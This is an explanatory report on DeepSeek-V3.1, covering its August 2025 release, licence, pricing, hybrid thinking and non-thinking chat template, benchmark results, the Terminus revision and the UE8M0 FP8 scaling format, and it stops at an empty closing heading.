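# DeepSeek-V3.1: The August 2025 Release Documents and the Hybrid Thinking Model

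## What did DeepSeek publish in August 2025?

In August 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, an arm of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model that can either answer a question at once or write out a chain of reasoning first. Until then DeepSeek had used a separate line of models for each. DeepSeek's *Change Log* dates V3, which answered at once, to 26 December 2024 and R1, which reasoned first, to 20 January 2025. R1 made the company famous. Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, recalls that it rivalled the best American models at a fraction of their cost. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May (the May version is R1-0528), then replaced both with V3.1.

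A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. A model card is the page a developer publishes with a model to describe what it is, how it was made and how it performed in tests. Models read and write in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a control mark. Training begins with pretraining on a large amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to converse, reason and use tools.

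### The order of events

DeepSeek released V3.1 before announcing it to the general public. It told a user group on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that its online model was now V3.1, and put the weights of V3.1-Base, the version without post-training, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

Reports disagree about the day DeepSeek announced and uploaded the model. Gizmochina (2025) dates the WeChat notice to 19 August, and Trivium China's *DeepSeek releases micro update* (2025) gives the same date for the announcement. VentureBeat dates the upload to Tuesday, 19 August. TechNode (2025) dates both to 20 August, with the notice in the evening and the upload after it. The V3.1-Base files were already on Hugging Face on 19 August, when a user, Tim324325, proposed a change to them in *здраствуйте*. The most likely sequence is that DeepSeek posted the notice on the evening of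 the 19th and uploaded the files around midnight in Beijing, when it was still the 19th in Europe and America.

The repository seems to have had no model card at first. The change that Tim324325 proposed was an empty README, the file that holds the card on Hugging Face. Toolnavs' *DeepSeek V3.1 Open Source Bulletin*, a weak source, explicitly reported no model card and no marked licence, and advised readers to hold off commercial use. Gizmochina named the MIT licence on 20 August, so that label may have gone up within a day. According to VentureBeat, a Reddit moderator called "Rookie" found four new special tokens, for search and for thinking, and other users posted a first score on the coding test Aider. DeepSeek had released V3 in much the same way in December 2024, with no card and no announcement, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* after finding the model on Hugging Face.

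DeepSeek officially released V3.1 on Thursday 21 August. Reuters' *Chinese startup DeepSeek releases upgraded AI model* (2025) was based on a statement that DeepSeek posted on WeChat that day. The English release note linked to the weights for both the base model and the finished V3.1.

### What each document contains

The English release note is a list of short points with little explanation. DeepSeek calls V3.1 "our first step toward the agent era", where an agent is a model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools. The note announces the two modes, faster reasoning than R1-0528 and better tool use. It also describes changes to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the model, billed by the token. The API name deepseek-chat now selected the non-thinking mode, and deepseek-reasoner the thinking mode. Three other changes mattered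 mainly to developers.

The first was a context length of 128K in both modes. Context length is the amount of text a model can process at once, and 128,000 tokens is roughly a book of 300 to 400 pages. Gizmochina, citing the WeChat group, reported that V3 already supported 128K internally and that DeepSeek had now switched it on everywhere, though several other outlets described the ability as new.

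The second was support for the API format of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Developers could now switch software built for Claude, including Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, to DeepSeek by changing an address and a key.

The third, strict function calling, was still in beta. In function calling, a developer describes a tool and its arguments in a fixed schema. The model replies with the tool's name and a set of arguments, and the developer's program runs the tool. Models sometimes get the form wrong, for instance by leaving out a required field, and the program fails. In strict mode, DeepSeek's server enforces the schema so that the output always has the right form, though the arguments can still be wrong.

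The Chinese release note on WeChat is longer than the English one. vpssos' *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released*, an unsigned English summary that seems to follow the Chinese note, reports that thinking mode uses 20 to 50 percent fewer tokens than R1-0528 at similar scores. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* quotes the Chinese note on the model's number format, UE8M0 FP8, along with a comment DeepSeek added about domestic chips. The English note omits the token figure, the number format and the comment.

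The model card is the most detailed of the documents. It describes the long-context training, names the number format and specifies, token by token, how to format a conversation for the model. A table gives results on 17 benchmarks, and the only models it includes besides V3.1 are DeepSeek's own V3-0324 and R1-0528. DeepSeek ran the search and software-engineering tests in its internal frameworks. The card has no section on safety. DeepSeek also published the chat template as a file and three sample agent transcripts, one on code and two on search.

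DeepSeek seems to have edited the card after the release. A copy in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3.1 GGUF*, a conversion of the model to another file format, lacks the words "on both model weights and activations" in its sentence on the number format. Today's card may therefore differ from the text of 21 August.

The brief entry for that day in the API change log repeats the main points and adds three scores on programming and command-line tasks. DeepSeek's Chinese log, the *更新日志*, has the same entry in slightly more restrained language. In the Chinese version, the thinking mode answers in "less time" than R1-0528, while the English has "significantly less time".

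Finally, DeepSeek sent developers an email, *Important Update* (2025), dated 20 August; a surviving copy arrived on 22 August. The email covers the same API changes, gives new prices and adds that "Legacy models will be retired."

DeepSeek did not publish a technical report with the release. TechTalks' *What we know so far about DeepSeek-V3.1* predicted that one would follow soon and show how DeepSeek had combined the two kinds of model. The model card cites only the V3 report of 2024, which covers the architecture and the general method of long-context training but not the post-training that made V3.1 a hybrid, because DeepSeek did that work later.

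### How DeepSeek made the model

V3.1 has the same structure as V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which large parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, according to Willison's note on that model. V3.1's model card lists 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion, or about 5.5 percent, are active for each token. The model therefore does an amount of computation per token closer to that of a much smaller model, but it still needs enough memory to hold all the experts. The files take up about 700 gigabytes, and TechTalks expected most organisations to rent access to the model for that reason.

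Many reports instead give 685 billion parameters, the size that Hugging Face displays for the files. Gizmochina and TechTalks mistook this for an increase over V3, but Willison had noted the same figure for V3 eight months earlier. The extra 14 billion are most likely the multi-token prediction module, an add-on that helps the model predict more than one token ahead. DeepSeek ships it with the V3 weights but leaves it out of its headline count.

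DeepSeek did change the training, by training the original V3 base model further on long text in two phases, first with passages of up to 32K tokens and then with up to 128K. According to the model card, the first phase used 630 billion tokens, ten times as many as for V3, and the second used 209 billion, 3.3 times as many. The total, 839 billion, is rounded to "840B" in the release note. These ratios imply that V3 had about 63 billion tokens in each phase, or about 126 billion in total, so V3.1 had between six and seven times as much long-text training. The figures also support what the WeChat group heard about context length, because V3 had already been through its own 128K phase.

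DeepSeek then post-trained the model to improve its tool use and agent work. The model card contains almost no other detail about this stage, and omits the method and the amount of data. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of V3.1 either. The $5.6 million figure reported in the press is an estimate for the original V3, which took 2.788 million GPU hours to train on Nvidia H800 chips.

### What the licence allows

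DeepSeek released both the repository and the weights under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the material for any purpose without payment. Anyone who passes on all or a substantial part of the material must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also disclaims all warranty and liability, so it gives a company that builds a product on V3.1 no claim against DeepSeek if the model fails.

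A firm that redistributes or hosts the model can also add its own terms. For example, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1 Overview* says that the NVIDIA Community Model License governs use of the model on NVIDIA's service.

The licence covers only what DeepSeek released: the weights, the configuration files, the chat template, the code to run the model and the sample transcripts. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code. Outsiders can therefore run V3.1, examine it and train it further, but they cannot reproduce it or check what text it was trained on. "Open weights" is a more accurate description than "open source", the term many headlines used.

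### What it cost to use

New API prices took effect on 5 September 2025 at 16:00 UTC, which was midnight in Beijing, so Reuters gives the date as 6 September. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 surpasses its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* lists the prices per million tokens as $0.56 for input, $0.07 for input already in DeepSeek's cache, and $1.68 for output. The cache stores text from earlier requests, so sending the same long document again costs less. At these rates, a request with 100,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 tokens of output cost about six cents, or about one cent if all the input was cached. At the time, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, and Anthropic charged up to $75 for Claude Opus 4.1.

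The email to developers gives a different output price, $1.12, and a different date, 4 September. 4 September is almost certainly wrong, since the release note and Reuters agree on the date. TechTalks and The Decoder both give the output price as $1.68. The email is dated one day before the release note, so it may reflect an earlier version of the plan.

When the new prices took effect in September, DeepSeek also ended its night-time discounts. Since February, V3 had cost half the normal price and R1 a quarter between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction, with Discounts Up to 75%*. In the weeks after V3.1's first update, DeepSeek announced in a post that it was cutting API prices by more than half.

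### How long V3.1 lasted

V3.1 was DeepSeek's current model for 32 days. The change log gives the succession:

| Date | Model | Effect on the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner lead to V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, a revision that fixed faults users had reported | Both names lead to Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Both names lead to V3.2-Exp |
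| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Both names lead to V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | New names; the old ones lead to V4-Flash for three more months |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | New name, deepseek-flash |

DeepSeek kept the same two API names when it changed the models they referred to, so a name alone does not identify a model. A test of "deepseek-chat" in September 2025 could have used V3.1, Terminus or V3.2-Exp, depending on the day. DeepSeek kept Terminus available at a temporary address until 15 October 2025 so that developers could compare it with its successor.

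In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue both old names on 24 July. The log runs to 13 November 2026 and has no later entry confirming the shutdown, but its entries since July use only the newer names. The V3.1 weights are still on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, and anyone with enough hardware can still run the model.

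## How does one model think or not think, and is it a better agent?

DeepSeek selects V3.1's thinking or non-thinking mode by changing how the prompt ends. Both modes use the same weights, and nothing inside the network switches reasoning on or off. The prompt's ending affects the output because the model generates text one token at a time, predicting each token from all the tokens before it.

### The last token of the prompt

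Before a conversation reaches the model, software formats it with a chat template, a fixed pattern in which control tokens mark where each speaker begins. The template also uses an opening and a closing think token to mark where reasoning starts and ends. According to DeepSeek's model card, a thinking-mode prompt ends with the opening token, and the model then writes its reasoning, the closing token, and the answer. A non-thinking prompt ends with the closing token, so the model goes straight to the answer, as if the reasoning were already finished. R1's prompts were similar to the thinking version, while V3's had no think token.

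The card gives an example conversation that opens with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". The user asks "Who are you?", the assistant reasons "Hmm" and answers "I am DeepSeek", and the user then asks "1+1=?". With thinking on, the template turns this into a start token, the instruction, the first question, a closing think token, "I am DeepSeek", an end token, the second question and an opening think token, with further tokens to mark the speakers. With thinking off, the only difference is that the final token is a closing think token.

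The template deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which is why "Hmm" is missing from both results, and leaves only a closing think token in front of each old answer. Earlier turns therefore look the same whichever mode produced them, and a user can change mode in the middle of a conversation. Deleting the reasoning also saves a lot of space, but the model then has no record of how it reached an earlier answer. The API followed the same rule. According to DeepSeek's guide to deepseek-reasoner, the server returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields and rejects any later request that includes the old reasoning.

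### How DeepSeek may have trained the two modes

The template works only because training taught the model what should follow each token. DeepSeek did not publish how it trained both behaviours into the August model. The closest account is *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), a short report on a later model. DeepSeek post-trained that model with the same pipeline, algorithm and data it had used for V3.1-Terminus, the September revision of V3.1.

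In that pipeline, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, competitive programming and search. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model, with different models writing the thinking and non-thinking examples. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, each answer receives a score, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. On reasoning and agent tasks, the score rewarded correctness and keeping to one language, and penalized length. The two releases were only a month apart, so DeepSeek may have trained the August model in much the same way, but it has not said so.

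### Do hybrid models keep their modes apart?

DeepSeek adopted the hybrid design just after a rival had dropped it. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3 models, which, according to Qwen's documentation, could switch between thinking and non-thinking "within a single model". On 21 July, according to ActuIA, the Qwen team announced a change on X. "We decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode", it wrote in the statement VentureBeat quotes, adding that it would train the two kinds of model separately to get the best quality. By 30 July, three weeks before V3.1 came out, it had released a matching pair of models, one for each mode. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, described the split as a reversal.

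*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well hybrid models separate the two modes, using Qwen3 rather than V3.1. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B solved 63 percent in thinking mode with about 11,400 tokens per answer, and 24 percent in non-thinking mode with about 4,100. Switching modes clearly has an effect, but an older Qwen model with no thinking mode used only about 1,700 tokens per answer on the same problems. Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers also contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models write when they check themselves. The older model's answers never contained them.

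Another language model was used to judge the non-thinking answers, and it classified 92 to 100 percent of them as containing reasoning. I would not rely on that figure, because the only prompt the paper prints in full includes an instruction to reason step by step, and any visible working counted as reasoning.

In a more informative, controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues trained several models from one base, including a hybrid and a model that only answered directly. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the direct model averaged 430 tokens and solved 53 percent. The hybrid in non-thinking mode averaged 2,971 tokens and solved 77 percent. In thinking mode it solved 86.1 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for a model trained only to think. In these small models, the hybrid design weakened control over length much more than it reduced accuracy.

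Reinforcement learning may be one cause of the leak. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in non-thinking mode only. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, while its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The researchers then took the small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes and restored its values from before the training. This removed 75 percent of the gain, so most of the improvement came from thinking mode resurfacing in non-thinking mode.

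V3.1's non-thinking gains over V3-0324 could have a similar source, though neither group tested this. If so, the leak is probably small. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, found that V3.1 used only slightly more tokens than V3-0324 in non-thinking mode.

### Which mode can use tools?

According to the model card, V3.1 supports general tool calls only in non-thinking mode. The developer's tool descriptions follow the system instruction, and the prompt ends with the closing think token. The model writes each call between special tokens, with the arguments in JSON, a standard text format for data. It can make several calls in one reply. Code agents use this format, so V3.1 edits files and runs commands without a separate stage of reasoning.

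Search has its own format, which works in thinking mode. The developer supplies a search tool, and the model calls it over several rounds before answering. One of DeepSeek's sample transcripts provides Python alongside the search tool. However, the API guide to deepseek-reasoner lists function calling as unsupported, so the search format was presumably useful mainly to people who ran the weights themselves.

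Artificial Analysis objected that the lack of function calling in thinking mode was "likely to substantially limit its ability to support agentic workflows". Competitors such as GPT-5 could already call tools while reasoning, which lets a model look something up, think about the result and decide what to look up next. V3.1 could call tools while reasoning only in searches.

DeepSeek removed the restriction with V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Its announcement called V3.2 "our first model to integrate thinking directly into tool-use" (DeepSeek, 2025). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), explains that the old template was a poor fit because deleting the reasoning after every message makes the model work through the whole problem again after each tool call. V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and drops it only when the user writes something new. DeepSeek has also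 reversed its rule for developers. Its current API guide, *Thinking Mode*, requires them to send the reasoning back in requests that use tools.

How much the restriction hurt V3.1's performance is less clear. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 percent in every set-up DeepSeek tried, including non-thinking mode, so thinking between tool calls added little there. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, V3.2 scored 46.4 with thinking and 39.3 without, but DeepSeek used different agent software for the two runs, so the gap may not come from thinking. The objection seems right about what developers could build with V3.1, but less convincing as an explanation of its coding scores.

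### The scores DeepSeek published

The model card compares each mode of V3.1 with the model it replaced. Scores are percentages, except on Codeforces, where they are ratings.

| Test | Task | V3.1 non-thinking | V3-0324 | V3.1 thinking | R1-0528 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in Python projects | 66.0 | 45.4 | – | 44.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 54.5 | 29.3 | – | 30.5 |
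| Terminal-bench | Complete jobs on a command line | 31.3 | 13.3 | – | 5.7 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | – | – | 30.0 | 8.9 |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same on the Chinese web | – | – | 49.2 | 35.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with Python and search | Answer expert questions using tools | – | – | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions, here with search | – | – | 93.4 | 92.3 |
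| LiveCodeBench | Solve recent programming-contest problems | 56.4 | 43.0 | 74.8 | 73.3 |
| Codeforces-Div1 | Compete in programming contests | – | – | 2091 | 1930 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Write and edit code in several languages | 68.4 | 55.1 | 76.3 | 71.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 91.8 | 90.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the same | 83.7 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
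| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 74.9 | 68.4 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions without tools | – | – | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Solve school-contest mathematics | 66.3 | 59.4 | 93.1 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 | The following year's problems | 49.8 | 51.3 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | Solve harder contest mathematics | 33.5 | 29.2 | 84.2 | 79.4 |

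V3.1 improved most on agent tasks. It beat both older models, V3-0324 and R1-0528, by more than 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than doubled V3-0324's score on Terminal-bench, and more than tripled R1-0528's on BrowseComp. Without tools, its thinking mode scored close to R1-0528 on most tests, with clearer gains on Codeforces, Aider-Polyglot and HMMT.

V3.1 also scored lower than its predecessor in four comparisons. Three of the declines are tiny: 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond (about two of 198 questions), and 1.5 on AIME 2025 in non-thinking mode (less than half a problem). The drop from 17.7 to 15.9 on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss because that test has more than 2,000 text questions.

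Shorter reasoning may partly explain why V3.2-Exp scored below Terminus on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek attributed the lower scores to the newer model generating fewer reasoning tokens, and the gap closed when DeepSeek tested intermediate versions that generated as many as Terminus.

### How many tokens did V3.1 save?

In its English release note, DeepSeek promised "big gains in thinking efficiency". Willison, in *DeepSeek 3.1*, relayed the writer Drew Breunig's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark results, which was that V3.1 matched R1-0528's scores on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench with 25 to 50 percent fewer tokens. This roughly matches the 20 to 50 percent that vpssos attributed to DeepSeek.

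Outside estimates of the token saving vary more. A commentator known as Teortaxes put it at half or more, while Artificial Analysis found that V3.1 used only "slightly fewer" tokens than R1. The comparisons may not cover the same tests, or the same version of R1, which The Decoder does not specify. DeepSeek's range is plausible for mathematics, science and contest programming, but Artificial Analysis's result is a reason not to expect the same saving on every task.

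### Do the agent scores hold up?

DeepSeek ran the two SWE-bench tests in its own agent framework, the software that gives the model its tools, returns their results and ends the run. A good framework can raise a model's score considerably. If DeepSeek ran V3.1 and its two earlier models in the same way, the score of 66.0 is a fair sign of progress over those models, but it is a poor basis for ranking V3.1 against another company's model.

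The search comparison is shakier because V3.1 searched with an internal framework that combined a commercial search service, a web page filter and a 128K context, whereas R1-0528 followed a "pre-defined workflow". The rise from 8.9 to 30.0 on BrowseComp reflects both a new model and a new way of searching, and their effects can't be separated using the card. Terminal-bench is the most convincing of the three headline results because DeepSeek used Terminus 1, a named agent framework from outside the company (unrelated to V3.1-Terminus).

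Independent results were more modest. Artificial Analysis gave V3.1 in thinking mode 60 on its intelligence index, which combines several tests, against 59 for R1. V3.1 scored below Alibaba's latest model and slightly below gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. *DeepSeek V3.1 Release*, a weaker source, reports a larger gain in non-thinking mode, from 44 for V3-0324 to 49. The one-point rise in thinking mode suggests that V3.1 was not much more capable overall than R1, but it does not contradict DeepSeek's claim of improvement in agent work, which an index of this kind can easily miss.

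Few outsiders have tested V3.1 as an agent. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, from Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, lists one result, a score of 20 percent on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code. The run cost $12.55, and no model on the leaderboard scored higher for less money. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body at NIST, tested V3.1 alongside two other DeepSeek models and four American ones. It found that the best DeepSeek model trailed the best American one on software tasks.

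In *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the SWE-bench score for a different reason, which was that hardly anyone was using the model. He wrote that a true 66 "would be very strong" and that people would have been talking about it after several days. He tried to poll his followers, but well over 90 percent of respondents only wanted to see the results. With most other companies, he would have taken the silence as a sign that the developer had targeted the benchmark. He gave DeepSeek more credit and concluded that the model was "a small incremental upgrade".

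A few quiet days on social media are weak evidence about a model's ability, and the few user complaints that Mowshowitz collected are little better. His suspicion about the benchmark deserves more attention. The V3.2-Exp report plots Terminus's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp throughout reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek was tracking both tests while it trained the model. This is common practice and does not mean that DeepSeek trained on the questions. But a developer who tracks a test can make choices that favour it, and the score may then overstate how well the model does on other work.

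Users posted an early Aider-Polyglot score of 71.6, between DeepSeek's own figures for the two modes. V3.1 was probably a better agent than V3-0324 and R1-0528, but at release nobody outside DeepSeek had established by how much.

### What Terminus fixed

Users soon found that V3.1 sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer or inserted stray characters, most notably "极" (Chinese for "extreme"), according to besthub.dev's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In code, a stray character can stop a program from running. In its Chinese note on Terminus, DeepSeek claims only to have eased these problems and calls the new output more stable.

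DeepSeek also worked further on the code and search agents. DeepSeek's card for Terminus gives scores before and after; these are the ones that moved by more than a point:

| Test | V3.1 | Terminus | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 30.0 | 38.5 | +8.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 15.9 | 21.7 | +5.8 |
| Terminal-bench | 31.3 | 36.7 | +5.4 |
| SimpleQA | 93.4 | 96.8 | +3.4 |
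| SWE-bench Multilingual | 54.5 | 57.8 | +3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.0 | 68.4 | +2.4 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 49.2 | 45.0 | −4.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2091 | 2046 | −45 |

Terminus got better at searching the English-language web and worse at searching the Chinese one, as The Decoder also reported. DeepSeek gave no reason, but it had changed the search agent's template and tools at the same time, so the model itself may not account for either difference. The new template and tools do not affect the two SWE-bench tests or Terminal-bench, and Terminus improved on all three. Its Codeforces rating, earned without tools, fell slightly.

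Current models score well above these results. In a 2026 evaluation published by NIST, CAISI measured 81 percent on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 74 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

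## What is UE8M0 FP8, and was it made for Chinese chips?

UE8M0 FP8 is the number format DeepSeek used to train V3.1. In a comment under its WeChat announcement, DeepSeek linked the format to upcoming Chinese chips, and shares in Chinese chip companies jumped the next day. The format comes from a 2023 industry standard written mostly by American companies, and some Nvidia chips already supported it.

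### Why 8-bit numbers need a shared scale

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent that sets the number's size, and the remaining bits hold a mantissa that sets its precision. Language models commonly use 16 bits per number. FP8 formats use 8, which halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3.1's 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and twice that at 16.

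DeepSeek uses an FP8 format called E4M3, which has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) gives its largest value as 448. The smallest positive value is about 0.002, and the format has few values in between. From 128 to 256, for example, it can represent only multiples of 16.

Many of a model's numbers don't fit this range well, so software divides them by a scale before storing them and multiplies by it again when using them. It chooses the scale so that the largest number just fits. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single unusually large number can make the rest less accurate. For example, if the largest value is 1,000, the scale is about 2.23, and anything smaller than about 0.002 becomes zero.

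DeepSeek limited this damage in V3 by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. Activations, the intermediate results a model computes as it processes text, have one scale for every 128 numbers. Weights have one for every 128-by-128 block. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, gives the same sizes, and DeepSeek's documentation for the V3 weight files lists E4M3 numbers and 128-by-128 blocks. V3.1 very likely kept these sizes, since it has V3's structure and its model card mentions a change only to the scale. In DeepSeek's trials on two smaller models, the training loss with this kind of FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

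### What the name means

UE8M0 is the format of the scale, and the numbers in the block are still ordinary FP8. The U stands for unsigned, E8 for eight exponent bits and M0 for no mantissa bits. Without a mantissa, the scale can only be a power of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. The byte holds the exponent plus 127, so a scale of 4, which is 2², is stored as 129.

V3's weight files store each scale as a 32-bit number, according to DeepSeek's documentation. Applying such a scale takes a full multiplication, whereas applying a power of two only changes the exponent. That is simpler to build into a chip and adds no rounding error as long as the result stays in range.

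The cost is a looser fit. Take a block whose largest number is 1,000 and which also contains a 3:

| Scale | 1,000 is stored as | and comes back as | 3 is stored as | and comes back as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.232 (exact) | 448 | 1,000 | 1.375 | about 3.07 |
| 4 (rounded up) | 256 | 1,024 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2 (rounded down) | 448 | 896 | 1.5 | 3 |

The exact scale preserves the 1,000 and slightly distorts the 3, while a scale of 4 does the reverse. A scale of 2 is too small, because 1,000 divided by 2 is 500, which the software cuts to the limit of 448. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Nvidia in which rounding the scale down harmed training and rounding it up solved the problem. DeepSeek's card does not give the rounding rule for V3.1.

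### Does it cut memory traffic by 75 percent?

UE8M0 shrinks each scale from 32 bits to 8. Geopolitechs wrote that it "reduces memory bandwidth overhead by 75%", which is correct for the scale alone. A block of 128 activations takes up 1,024 bits plus its scale, so UE8M0 reduces the total from 1,056 bits to 1,032, or by about 2 percent. For weights, where 16,384 numbers share a scale, the saving is about 0.02 percent.

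Replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones throughout would also save 75 percent, but V3 already used FP8. Geopolitechs also says UE8M0 has a wider range and loses less precision. Neither claim is true compared with V3's scales, which are 32-bit floating-point numbers. These also have eight exponent bits, and their mantissa makes them more precise.

The format helps most on chips that can apply the scales themselves. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, whose matrix-multiplication circuits cannot apply a separate scale to each block. V3's software therefore moves partial results to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 numbers, multiplies them by the scales there, and adds them up. In the V3 report, DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build in support for block scales. It repeated the request in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* in May 2025, three months before V3.1.

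### The microscaling standard

Such chips already had a common standard. In September 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware specifications, issued the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), written by people at Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm. It defines "microscaling" formats, in which a small block of numbers shares a scale. The format closest to V3.1's is MXFP8, which combines 32 FP8 numbers with one scale in E8M0, the same format as UE8M0.

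Nvidia built the standard into Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper (the H800 is a Hopper chip). *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that Blackwell's matrix circuits take the numbers together with their scales, while Hopper's take no scales. MXFP8 is also the default FP8 method on Blackwell in Nvidia's training software, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Mishra and colleagues at Nvidia were already using the spelling "UE8M0" in June 2025, before V3.1 came out.

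V3.1's blocks are larger than the standard's, but four standard blocks of 32 numbers with the same scale are equivalent to one block of 128. The conversion is exact only if the scale is a power of two, because the standard cannot store any other scale. Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a software library for training, converts 128-number blocks for Blackwell this way and stops with an error if a scale is not a power of two. With UE8M0, V3.1's numbers can go straight into microscaling hardware, whereas V3's would first need new scales and have to be rounded again.

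### What did DeepSeek say the format was for?

DeepSeek explained UE8M0 FP8 differently in the model card and the WeChat comment, and left it out of the English release note. In the model card, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3.1 with the format "to ensure compatibility with microscaling data formats", and did not mention Chinese chips. In the WeChat comment, as translated in Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), it described the format as "designed for the next-generation domestically-produced chips that are about to be released". DeepSeek did not name a chipmaker or say whether the chips would train models or only run them. It did not respond to Jiang's request for comment, according to *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*.

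Read literally, the comment is wrong, because UE8M0 was part of a public standard almost two years before V3.1 and no Chinese company helped write that standard. A more sensible reading is that DeepSeek chose the format for V3.1 because it expected new Chinese chips to follow the same standard. The comment would then identify the chips DeepSeek had in mind, which is consistent with the standard given in the card.

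Some evidence supports this reading. Hopper chips cannot apply the scales in their matrix circuits, so UE8M0 brought DeepSeek little benefit on the hardware it was known to have. The change makes more sense as preparation for other chips, but those could have included Nvidia's Blackwell. DeepSeek had already mentioned Blackwell in the V3 report, where it called its own method "highly consistent" with microscaling. The model card also directs readers to DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication library, which is for Nvidia GPUs.

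DeepSeek also had a numerical reason to use powers of two. V3 already used them as scales for some activations, including a group that the software had to rearrange into different blocks during training. Power-of-two scales avoided an extra rounding error in that step. V3.1 extended the practice to the rest of the model.

### Did all of V3.1 use it?

When DeepSeek edited the card to specify both weights and activations, it also added the link to its library and told users to put both in UE8M0 format when they run the model. Neither addition appears in Hugging Face's copy of the earlier card or in the copy in a mirror of DeepSeek's own files. The advice matters because the files contain only the weights. Software computes the activations as the model runs, and if it scales them differently than DeepSeek did in training, the results can shift slightly. Both versions of the card give compatibility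 with microscaling as the reason for using UE8M0.

In the model card for Terminus, the September update, DeepSeek says that the parameters of one layer, self_attn.o_proj, do not follow the UE8M0 format, and promises to correct this in future models. This layer combines the results of the model's attention step, in which each token draws on information from earlier ones. DeepSeek did not explain the fault or say whether the August model had it too. A chip that accepts only power-of-two scales would need a converted copy of that layer.

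### How investors and the press took the comment

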